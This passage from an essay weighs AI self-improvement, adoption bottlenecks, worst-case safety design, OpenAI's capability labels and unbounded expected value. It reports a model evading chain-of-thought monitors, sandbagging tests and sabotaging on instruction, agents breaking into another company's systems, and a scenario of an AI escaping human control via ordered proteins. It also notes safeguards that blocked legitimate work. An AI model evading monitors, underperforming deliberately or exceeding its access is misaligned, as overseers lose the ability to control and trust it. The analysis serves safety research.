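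Claude gained 16 points across models released from February 2025 onwards. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that using Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% a point. The loop needs 15% a point to sustain itself, so on these numbers it was not yet doing so.

This result is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Speeding up staff also raises total research effort by a smaller proportion, since research needs computing power as well as people. These points suggest that the true figure is below 9%. But one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times.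 That rate would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, because the improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than those from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, such as shortages of data or computing power. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and conclude that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

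One of these ways is that AI may quickly run out of improvements it can find, and there is some direct evidence for it. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each 1% gain had taken them roughly 16 hours. The models started from a late record in the contest, with up to $10,000 each to spend on computing. According to The Decoder, AI agents had made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, starting with the low-hanging fruit. The harvest speeds up when the robot arrives, then slows down again unless the robot also grows taller.

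It also matters which parts of the work AI improves. Suppose training a system takes two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free. Training then costs half as much, and further progress on that step can't lower the cost any more. Such a spurt of growth can look just like the beginning of an explosion while it lasts. Cunningham and colleagues think these spurts are likely, because AI will help more with tasks where the answer is easy to check.

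### From capability to effects

So far A has stood for capability at AI research, which is the only capability the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help to produce everything else. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones lag, for example if AI surpassed people at optimising code but lacked the data to become good at other practical work. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in both. We might then see breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

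Even within software, a large gain in AI capability can have a much smaller effect. When AI writes code faster, somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and fit it into existing systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

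In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) build a general argument on such gaps. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which depends on how fast people and institutions can change. When factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, the largest gains came only after owners had redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, and to do so even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

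One reply is that AI may make its own adoption easier. Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI could plan the reorganisation of the factory, write the software and train the staff. It could also use the computers and tools people already have. How much this helps depends on what is holding adoption back. It would help a firm that lacks expertise, but it would do much less for a drug company that has to wait two years to see whether patients survive.

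A second reply is that the loop needs very little of this adoption to keep going. An AI company can use its own systems the day it finishes them. It needs money for chips and electricity, but Cunningham and colleagues note that AI firms already spend their growing revenue on more computing power, which makes their systems more capable and brings in more revenue. Obstacles outside the company can interrupt this cycle. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

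After both replies, Narayanan and Kapoor still have a strong argument about timing but a weaker one about size, because slow adoption delays a technology's effects without necessarily making them smaller in the end. Electricity, for example, transformed factories, though it took decades.

### Getting round the bottlenecks

Yudkowsky's scenario avoids the slow steps. An AI first improves itself using software and computers it can already reach. By the time these gains run out, it can predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular machinery. It then uses this machinery to make faster processors, so it no longer depends on human factories. Yudkowsky contrasts an AI with a heap of uranium, which won't push the control rod back out. A system that pursues goals will look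 for a way past whatever is stopping it, unless its preferences forbid that.

The scenario is weakest where it replaces experiments with thinking. AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein structures, but designing a working molecular factory is much harder. If the AI's first designs failed, it would have to design and order new ones, wait three days and try again. A thousand consecutive rounds would take more than eight years. An AI could run many trials at once and learn more from each than people do, so the process might take much less time. Nobody knows how far intelligence can reduce the number of trials, and Yudkowsky and the sceptics still disagree about it.

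An AI might need far fewer steps to do great harm than to do great good. A new medicine helps people only after trials, manufacture and prescription, and someone can block it at each stage. An attack on computer systems needs no one's consent and can use machines its victims have already installed. Regulators and courts also move slowly, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a sudden rise in capabilities would leave less time to set up safeguards. Slow adoption may therefore delay the benefits of AI for decades but do much less to protect against its dangers.

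## Designing for the most powerful AI

The evidence on self-improvement leaves it unclear how powerful AI will become. A designer doesn't need to know this if she can build an AI that stays safe at every level of power it might reach. Yudkowsky made this argument for precaution in *Creating Friendly AI*, starting from the example of a toll bridge.

### The toll bridge

If the planners of a toll bridge expect 10,000 vehicles a day, a cautious accountant should estimate revenue from 5,000, and a cautious engineer should design the bridge for 100,000, most of them fifteen-ton trucks. These figures don't contradict each other, because neither is a prediction. The accountant picks a low number to protect the owners from bankruptcy, while the engineer picks a high one so that the bridge won't collapse under the drivers.

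Yudkowsky thought that caution about AI divides in the same way. A forecaster who doesn't want to exaggerate assumes that progress will be slow and that people will stay in charge. For a designer these are the risky assumptions, since an AI that is safe only while people are in charge becomes dangerous as soon as they lose control. He set the two kinds of caution side by side, roughly as follows:

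| | Cautious for a forecaster | Cautious for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| How AI improves itself | Slowly, with human help or real-world experiments | Rapidly and on its own |
| Intelligence needed to begin | Close to human | No general intelligence |
| Time to get far beyond humans | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Changes its friendliness must survive | Minor | Drastic |
| Balance of power | AI has to cooperate with people to survive | AI has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody |
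| If the first version goes wrong | Someone can pull the plug | There is no second chance |

A further list sets out what the designer should assume about the AI's development: that the hardware makes errors, that the AI would probably succeed in hiding harmful thoughts if it tried, and that the programmers have made fundamental philosophical mistakes.

Yudkowsky also points out that more is at stake if AI is powerful. His 0.1% calculation is part of this argument, which weighs the stakes by their probability. It is separate from the bridge argument, which doesn't use probability.

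### Why no probability is needed

It can do without one if three things are true:

1. A design that is safe for a powerful AI is also safe for any weaker one.
2. People can find a design that is safe for the most powerful AI that might arise.
3. That design costs no more than a less safe one.

The stronger design prevents a disaster if powerful AI arrives, and does no worse than the alternative if only weak AI arrives. Someone who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at one in a million should therefore choose the same design as someone who is certain it will happen.

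Designing for the most powerful AI is harder than designing a bridge for the heaviest tank, because an engineer can look up the tank's weight. If nobody knows of a limit to the power of AI, there may be no most powerful system to design for, and a design that works for an AI a thousand times more capable than a person may fail for one a million times more capable. The designer therefore needs a reason for safety that doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. A lock doesn't provide one, because it holds only until the AI learns to pick it. Yudkowsky hoped instead to build an AI that wants to learn what friendliness is and to remain friendly, so that it would use any extra ability to do this better.

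### How weaker systems can still fail

This hope creates a difficulty with less intelligent AIs. A minivan doesn't have to help hold up the bridge it crosses, but here the AI's own intelligence has to help keep it safe, so a less intelligent AI may be less safe. It might sincerely want to help the drivers in its city and still misjudge what would help them.

Yudkowsky claims only that an AI that stays friendly when armed with nanotechnology is "likely" to be friendly when it runs the traffic lights. He also thinks that a self-modifying AI could fairly easily make its friendliness withstand hardware faults, but that this may be difficult for an AI below human level.

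Preparing for the largest accident can also draw attention away from smaller ones. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut, and the leak lasted more than two hours. The emergency pumps came on automatically, as they would have after a large break, but the operators did not understand what was happening. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the regulator had concentrated on large breaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size.

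Pigford, one of the commissioners, added in *Supplemental View* that engineers had analysed and predicted this type of accident, but that it needed more emphasis. So the smaller case was known, but people had not prepared for it well enough. The same could happen with AI if people plan only for a system that takes over within hours and overlook a weaker one that corrupts hospital records unnoticed for months.

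### Preparing for the wrong danger

A design can also fail because the danger is of a different kind from the one the designer imagined. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is a paraphrased transcript of a call in which Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, raised this objection. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to know whether Yudkowsky's institute was doing useful work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, thought it was, and compared the work to defusing a bomb.

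Amodei accepted the case for being conservative about dangerous possibilities, but he thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to what actually happened. In the bomb analogy, there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people expected. What they thought would defuse it might even be what was most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may not be able to think of any way to help the bomb squad, in which case they should work on other problems.

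Tallinn replied that intelligence is obviously explosive, given how much humans have disrupted the planet in the last 100,000 years. He could hardly imagine the world not changing completely if people created systems as far above humans as humans are above insects. He concluded that the burden of proof lay with those who said the institute's work could not be useful.

Tallinn's reply gives a good reason to expect large effects, but Amodei was asking whether anyone knew what to do about them. An engineer can strengthen a bridge for tanks because she knows heavy loads break bridges. If she knew only that something very destructive was coming, she couldn't tell whether more steel would help.

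In the emails that followed, Karnofsky said he expected the first AI with general intelligence to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user. The main danger from such an AI is a user who asks it how to take over the world. Giving the AI friendly goals of its own would not reduce that danger, because it only answers questions.

Tallinn agreed that research on friendliness would probably not help much in that situation, though it might help someone build a friendly AI first. He also argued that Karnofsky had described only one of many possible kinds of AI, and that researchers needed to consider all of them. His second point is a fair reply to anyone who would ignore powerful independent AI. But if there are many kinds, a design that deals with the most powerful kind may not protect people from the others.

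### What the extra margin costs

The argument is strongest when the added safety takes little extra work. Yudkowsky expected people to develop AI on ordinary computers, but he thought it fair to require that the AI's friendliness could also survive on hardware prone to radiation errors. If a few corrupted bits could destroy its friendliness, that friendliness probably wouldn't survive the AI's changes to its own design either, so the precaution is worthwhile even if radiation never corrupts the hardware. He advised designers not to give up too soon on conservative assumptions, since meeting them might be easier than they expected.

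When the margin is expensive, probability comes back in. Let *c* be the extra cost of the stronger design, *L* the loss it would prevent if the powerful system arrived, and *p* the probability of that. On an expected-value calculation, the stronger design is worth buying if

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that strengthening a bridge for tanks costs $2 million and could prevent a collapse that would cost $200 million. The work is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the collapse, so the engineer has to estimate how likely tanks are to cross the bridge. If the possible loss has no upper limit, any positive probability of preventing it justifies any finite cost. A designer who reasons this way is relying on expected value, and faces all the difficulties that come with unlimited stakes.

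Designing for the most powerful AI may itself reduce safety. If a careful developer spends two more years on its design, a careless one may finish first, and the extra safety margin then protects nobody because the careful design is not the one in use.

### When the problem becomes impossible

Yudkowsky concedes that one can always make assumptions "so conservative that the problem becomes impossible". His example starts from an assumption in his own table, that self-improvement could begin in a system without general intelligence. He is not sure that any amount of programming or training could make a sufficiently stupid system friendly in a way that would last until it became superhuman. He also thinks that letting a diverse population of AIs evolve would make friendliness substantially harder.

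If every design fails under the chosen assumptions, a designer can't use those assumptions to choose between designs. One response is to relax an assumption, for instance by deciding that self-improvement requires something close to human intelligence. But that is a forecast, and the designer needs evidence for it.

Another response is to keep the unmanageable case from arising. The owners of a bridge can ban tanks, and developers can decide not to evolve populations of AIs. This avoids the need for a forecast, but only if every developer observes the ban. If some won't, and no design could cope with the result, the assumptions give a reason to stop anyone from building such systems, which is a matter for policy rather than design.

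### Design assumptions and forecasts

People who design secure messaging systems assume that someone is intercepting every message. They don't believe this, so pointing out that most messages interest nobody is no objection to their designs. Similarly, the belief that AI will improve slowly is not by itself a reason against designing for rapid improvement. A critic would have to show that such a design takes too many resources, fails for weaker systems or can't be found.

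The opposite mistake is to treat the assumption as evidence. A bank that lent money on the engineer's figure of 100,000 vehicles a day would lose it. Similarly, deciding that we should design for a takeoff within hours gives no support to the claim that one will happen. The designer's column in the table contains six assumptions, and each one makes a design more robust but makes a forecast that includes it less probable. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance of all six would be 1 in 64, or under 2%. They aren't independent, since rapid self-improvement would make several of the others more likely, but all six together can't be more probable than the least likely of them.

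Confusing a design assumption with a prediction can lead to bad decisions about safety. A designer who assumes, as a precaution, that nobody will be able to switch off the AI should still install a switch, but one who firmly predicts that the switch would never work might not bother.

Yudkowsky based his forecast of a very rapid takeoff on how he expected self-improvement to work, not on the need for caution in design. Robin Hanson's and David Thorstad's objections to a rapid intelligence explosion therefore count against his forecast but not, by themselves, against his advice to designers.

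The worst case is also a reasonable prediction in one situation, when the AI is hostile. Unlike a truck crossing a bridge, a hostile AI might search for the weakest part of its safeguards, and if it is capable enough, even a very obscure flaw is likely to matter. The designer still has to establish how likely the AI is to be hostile, because the design assumption is not evidence of that.

### Precautionary labels at OpenAI

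AI companies face a smaller version of the designer's problem whenever they finish a model, because they can't be sure what it can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability, including "High" and "Critical", and requires safeguards for each. The company sometimes treats a model as having reached a level before it knows that the model has.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks with online tools, as High in biology and chemistry. It did so although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, according to its *ChatGPT agent system card*. The safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone to make a bioweapon and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same label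 for the same reason.

The label also calls for security controls at the company, and it protects people only if safeguards like these work. A critic writing in *ChatGPT Agent* objected that the standard for the controls was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

In February 2026 OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary thresholds", one for each skill that past severely harmful attacks had required: finding serious vulnerabilities, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. A model that fails any test is not High, but passing them all shows only that it might be, because the tests are easier than real attacks. One reason is that the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and respond.

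GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, but failed every challenge in the security company Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks. Given this mixed evidence, OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out.

The safeguards burdened some users. Under the policy described in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent suspicious requests to a weaker model, and people who lost access could regain it by verifying their identity. The company expected this to affect very little traffic but admitted that the monitors would sometimes flag legitimate work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* names security professionals among those who might be affected. Because they find and repair vulnerabilities, a safeguard that slows them down may give up some safety to gain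 more elsewhere.

The launch also showed how easily a precaution can be restated as fact. Fortune (2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", although the company had only declined to rule this out. OpenAI had been more careful with the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stating that the model was not High and, separately, that it was designing the release with future capability growth in mind.

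### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the Critical level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

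The company responded by isolating its test environments, restricting the model's network access and monitoring it for dangerous actions whenever it was used as an agent. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the release would be slower as a result.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, a claim about the model that needed positive evidence. In tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a well-protected operating system.

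If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, it would have worked on Astra for more than three weeks under weaker controls. That favours acting early, but one case in which the worry proved correct can't show how often such labels are unnecessary. The precaution was also fairly easy to take. If it had required a delay of several years, the company would have needed a better reason than being unable to rule something out, since very little can be ruled out completely.

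Even so, the label had drawbacks. In the weeks before the determination, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it planned to limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. It warned other users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some delays that summer had other causes. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because its agents had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and it did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

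OpenAI designed its safeguards both for malicious users and for a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for, so they cover Karnofsky's danger as well as Yudkowsky's. The company assumes that its current model has the highest level of capability its tests haven't ruled out, not that it is the most powerful AI imaginable. This keeps the problem manageable, but OpenAI must repeat the process for each new model.

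The difference shows in how OpenAI uses monitors that read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes down as it works. The monitors are a second layer of protection behind the model's training, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing power they use as "significant". When the company told Astra to evade them, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. The company takes this seriously but points out that it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. That response relies on a judgement about how Astra will probably behave, whereas Yudkowsky's list has the designer assume that the AI can hide its thoughts and requires the design to be safe even if it does.

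## Expected value when outcomes have no upper limit

When extra safety takes substantial money or effort, a designer has to weigh that against the chance of needing it, usually by calculating expected value, as Yudkowsky does in his 0.1% calculation. This method works when the outcomes have a limit, but without one the expected value may not be finite. Mathematicians have known this for three centuries from the St. Petersburg game.

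### The St. Petersburg game

Nicolas Bernoulli described the problem in a letter of 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. In the usual modern version, the player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second and $8 if it happens on the third, with the prize doubling for each further toss. The first head comes on toss *n* with probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, and the prize is then 2<sup>*n*</sup> dollars, so the expected value is

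½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Anyone who maximises expected money should therefore pay any price for a ticket, even though the chance of winning more than $100 is only 1 in 64.

The infinite total depends on prizes that almost nobody would win, so at least in this game, even an enormous limit on the prizes can leave a ticket worth little. A casino with $1.1 billion can cover at most 30 tosses, which makes a ticket worth about $30. If the prizes could rise to 10<sup>58</sup> dollars, one for each life in Bostrom's largest estimate, a ticket would still be worth only about $192.

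Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. If the utility of a prize is its logarithm to base 2, the expected utility of the game is only 2, the same as the utility of a certain $4. But if the prizes are instead $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the last, the utilities double each time, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, and the expected utility is infinite again. A game like this can be designed for any utility function with no upper limit.

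*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) shows that no price, finite or infinite, is exactly right for the original ticket. The ticket is worth more than any finite sum, because the first *n* tosses alone are worth *n* dollars. But every prize is finite, so a person who owned something better than every finite sum would be foolish to swap it for a ticket.

### Pascal's mugging

The game is easy to dismiss because it requires a casino with unlimited money. The scenario in Yudkowsky's essay *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) requires only a stranger who makes a threat. He demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number far too large to write out in digits. He is almost certainly lying, but an expected-value maximiser has to multiply the tiny chance that he isn't by the number of people, and Yudkowsky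 argues that the product is still enormous.

The name refers to Pascal's wager, in which the infinite reward of heaven makes it worth believing in God however unlikely he is to exist. A common objection is that other possible gods might punish believers, and since all the rewards and punishments are infinite, they cancel out. But finite amounts cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* objected that the stranger was just as likely to kill the people if he got the money. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even a tiny difference in probability decides the matter when multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3.

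Yudkowsky was thinking about how to build an AI. A person would dismiss the mugger's threat as absurd, but an AI that calculated every probability might let it override all its other goals. He admitted that he had no satisfactory answer, though he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay the mugger.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the case as a dialogue, with smaller numbers and a promise in place of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal refuses because he thinks a repayment that large is much less likely than a small one.

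The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance (10<sup>−16</sup>) that the man has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) extra happy days for it. The expected gain, in happy days, is

10<sup>−16</sup> × 10<sup>18</sup> − 1 = 99

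Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

His mistake, if he made one, was to agree to the same probability for every promise. He had turned down the money because a larger repayment seemed less likely. If he had reasoned the same way about happy days, by lowering the probability at least as fast as the promise grew, the mugger could not have persuaded him by promising more.

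### Why the payoffs outgrow the probabilities

Whether the probability can keep up depends on how easily the mugger can name a larger number. Yudkowsky's number is in up-arrow notation, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised. Each additional arrow repeats the operation before it:

3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3<sup>27</sup> = 7,625,597,484,987

3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3) = a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes

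The number 3↑↑↑↑3 belongs to a sequence that starts with 3. Each later number is a tower of exponents, all threes, whose height is the previous number. The third number in the sequence is 3↑↑↑3, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is the number in position 3↑↑↑3.

Assessing such a threat requires a prior, which is the probability it should have before there is any evidence about it. Occam's razor favours simple hypotheses, and one way to make this exact is to write each hypothesis as a computer program. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is *L* bits long, its prior is about 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so every extra bit halves the probability. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, uses a complexity prior of this kind.

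A short program can calculate a very large number. Suppose adding an arrow takes eight bits. Changing the threat from 3↑↑↑3 people to 3↑↑↑↑3 then divides its probability by 256, but multiplies the number of victims by far more. The mugger's magic powers would take a lot of code to describe, which makes his story much less probable, but by the same factor whatever number he names.

Yudkowsky imagines a probability that begins with a decimal point and a string of zeros as long as the Bible, which would be a few million zeros. Even a tower of four threes (3^3^3^3) has 3.6 trillion digits, so multiplying it by that probability removes only a few million of them.

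A prior could also penalise hypotheses that would take a lot of time or memory to compute. Yudkowsky accepts that this would block the mugger's argument, but doubts that such hypotheses are less likely to be true. Lights painted on a backdrop would take less computation than real galaxies, but that gives us little reason to think the galaxies are painted.

### De Blanc's theorem

The difficulty doesn't depend on anyone making a threat. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that enters numbers into an unknown environment and gets numbers back. The environment is a function, and the agent has tried only finitely many inputs. Let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub> and so on be the functions that computer programs can calculate, and let *p* be the agent's probabilities. The theorem has three conditions:

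1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that gives an answer for every input and fits the results so far.
2. These probabilities don't fall too fast. Some computable function *q* stays below them, so that 0 < *q*(*n*) ≤ *p*(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) for each such φ<sub>*n*</sub>.
3. The utility function *U* is unbounded, and some unbounded computable function *W* stays below it in size, so that |*W*(*m*)| ≤ |*U*(*m*)| for every output *m*.

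For any input *k* that the agent hasn't tried, the expected utility is

EU(*k*) = Σ *p*(*f*) × *U*(*f*(*k*))

where *f* runs over all the agent's hypotheses. De Blanc proves that this series does not converge, which means that its running total never settles on a finite number.

The proof compares how fast program outputs grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Let *B*(*j*) be the largest output that any of the first *j* programs gives for input *k*. *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often, while the second condition ensures that the probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function. De Blanc uses the programs with huge outputs to construct hypotheses that fit all the agent's data. For infinitely many of these hypotheses, the size of the utility is at least 1/*p*, where *p* is the hypothesis's probability. Each adds a term of size at least *p* × 1/*p* = 1, so the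 series can't converge. The St. Petersburg sum fails to converge for the same reason, since every toss adds a dollar.

A bounded utility function always has a finite expected value. De Blanc therefore concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and learns. If the utility it can compute has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If there is no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. Learning doesn't solve the problem, because infinitely many of the hypotheses that cause it fit whatever the agent has seen.

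This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, as if a person cared about seeing her family but not about the family itself. De Blanc thinks this may be the paper's most questionable assumption. Without it, the proof no longer applies, but the sums may still fail to converge. He also suggests using an uncomputable utility function or ruling out some computable environments, but thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy.

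*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also finds that an upper limit matters. In its model of AIs that design their successors, expected utility converges if the AIs' fitness has an upper limit and average utility varies continuously with fitness. Without that limit, guaranteeing convergence requires further assumptions. This result is weaker than de Blanc's, since the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that expected utility diverges.

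### Two tickets and the sure-thing principle

Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who places no upper limit on the value of outcomes will make bad choices, as well as face undefined sums. If they are right, such a person can't choose sensibly just by ignoring those sums.

Russell and Isaacs begin with the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If you would take an umbrella whether you learned that your train was late or on time, you should take it without waiting to find out. Russell and Isaacs extend the principle to questions with infinitely many possible answers. Let *E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the answers, each with a positive probability. If option A is at least as good as option B given every *E*<sub>*i*</sub>, then A is at least as good as B overall. If A is also better given at least one *E*<sub>*i*</sub>, then A is better overall.

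In their example, Lin values each dollar as much as the last and holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. Someone across town offers to swap it for $100 plus a ticket to an equally good game played with a different coin. The round trip by taxi costs $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the second game has paid only $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and has lost the $50 fare.

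She would have done the same whatever the second game paid, because the payout had to be finite. She was therefore certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home. She can avoid the trip if she foresees this, but in another version of the story she would pay $50 to avoid learning the result of her own game.

Lin would prefer the first ticket if she learned the second game's result, whatever it was, so the infinite sure-thing principle implies that she should prefer the first ticket now. By the same reasoning about the first game's result, she should also prefer the second ticket now, but she can't strictly prefer each ticket to the other. Anyone with an unbounded utility function faces the same conflict, since they could construct a St. Petersburg game from outcomes they value.

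Russell and Isaacs rule out an endless series of options in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. Infinite value isn't the cause of the problem, since someone could hold that a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park without violating the principle.

Some philosophers would defend Lin by arguing that each of her choices was reasonable when she made it and that rationality requires nothing more. This defence would also weaken one of the best arguments for Savage's original principle, which is central to expected utility theory. Russell and Isaacs are nevertheless unsure whether to accept their own conclusion. They discuss an example from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension to his life. His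 preferences seem sensible, but they are unbounded, so he could end up in Lin's position.

### Why the argument no longer singles out AI

Suppose someone argues that preparing for AI comes first because its effects might exceed any number one can name. That possibility alone doesn't make the expected value infinite, as in Thorstad's model of constant extinction risk. The probabilities of larger effects must also fall slowly enough. De Blanc's theorem shows that they do for an agent that takes every computable hypothesis seriously, and the theorem applies to every action the agent might take.

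Preparing for AI then has no finite expected value, but the same reasoning can apply to everyday actions. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. This time the case for buying it rests on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. If the value of that future has no upper limit, buying the pint could have infinite expected value too.

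Comparing AI with the pint gives no useful answer. Suppose work on AI is a million times more likely than the pint to lead to the vast outcomes. An infinite expected value divided by a million is still infinite, so if both expected values are infinite, they are equal. If vast losses are possible as well as vast gains, both expected values may be undefined, in which case we can't rank them. Either way, the claim that AI's effects have no limit gives no reason to put AI first.

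A defender of the argument could try to compare the options without relying on their total expected values. A St. Petersburg ticket with a dollar attached is clearly better than the same ticket alone, although both have an infinite expected value. Similarly, preparing for AI would be the better choice if she could show that, for every level of value, it gave us a better chance than the pint of exceeding that level. Research on AI can help her show this up to the limits of known physics, but beyond them the comparison depends on hypotheses about unknown physics or magical powers, and we learn very little about those from research on AI.

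She could instead accept a limit. If no action can affect more than 10<sup>58</sup> lives, all the sums are finite, and preparing for AI may well have a far higher expected value than buying a drink. Her case then depends on how likely the preparation is to work and how many lives it would affect.

### Hanson's leverage penalty

Another way to keep the sums finite is to argue that effects become less probable as fast as they become larger. (Bounded utility and probability discounting change only how one uses the probabilities.) Robin Hanson suggested an argument of this kind in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. If the lives of *N* people depend on one person's decision, only one of the *N* + 1 people involved is the person deciding. Someone who claims to be that person is claiming to be very unusual, so one should divide the prior probability of the claim by about *N*, a reduction known as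 the leverage penalty.

Suppose a mugger threatens to kill a trillion people, and you would give his story a one-in-a-million chance if its size didn't matter. With the penalty, the expected number of lives you save by paying him is

10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−12</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> = 10<sup>−6</sup>

If the mugger raises the number to 10<sup>100</sup>, the penalty rises in proportion, so paying him still saves an expected millionth of a life. Giving the same five dollars to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000 would save a thousandth of a life, a thousand times as much. He gains nothing by making a larger threat, but he can still persuade you with evidence. If he did something that made his story ten thousand times more likely, you should pay him.

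The penalty also avoids de Blanc's result. Combined with a complexity prior, it gives a hypothesis involving *N* lives a probability of about 2<sup>−*L*</sup>/*N*. Each hypothesis then adds only about 2<sup>−*L*</sup> to the expected number of lives, and if the programs are suitably encoded, these amounts sum to at most 1 across all hypotheses. Such a prior doesn't meet the theorem's second condition, because it falls too fast for any computable function to stay below it.

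One weakness of the penalty is that it is based on the number of people affected. Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal alone, so Pascal isn't claiming any special power over others. A defender could base the penalty on days of life instead, but would then have to explain why a very long life is improbable in the same way as very great influence.

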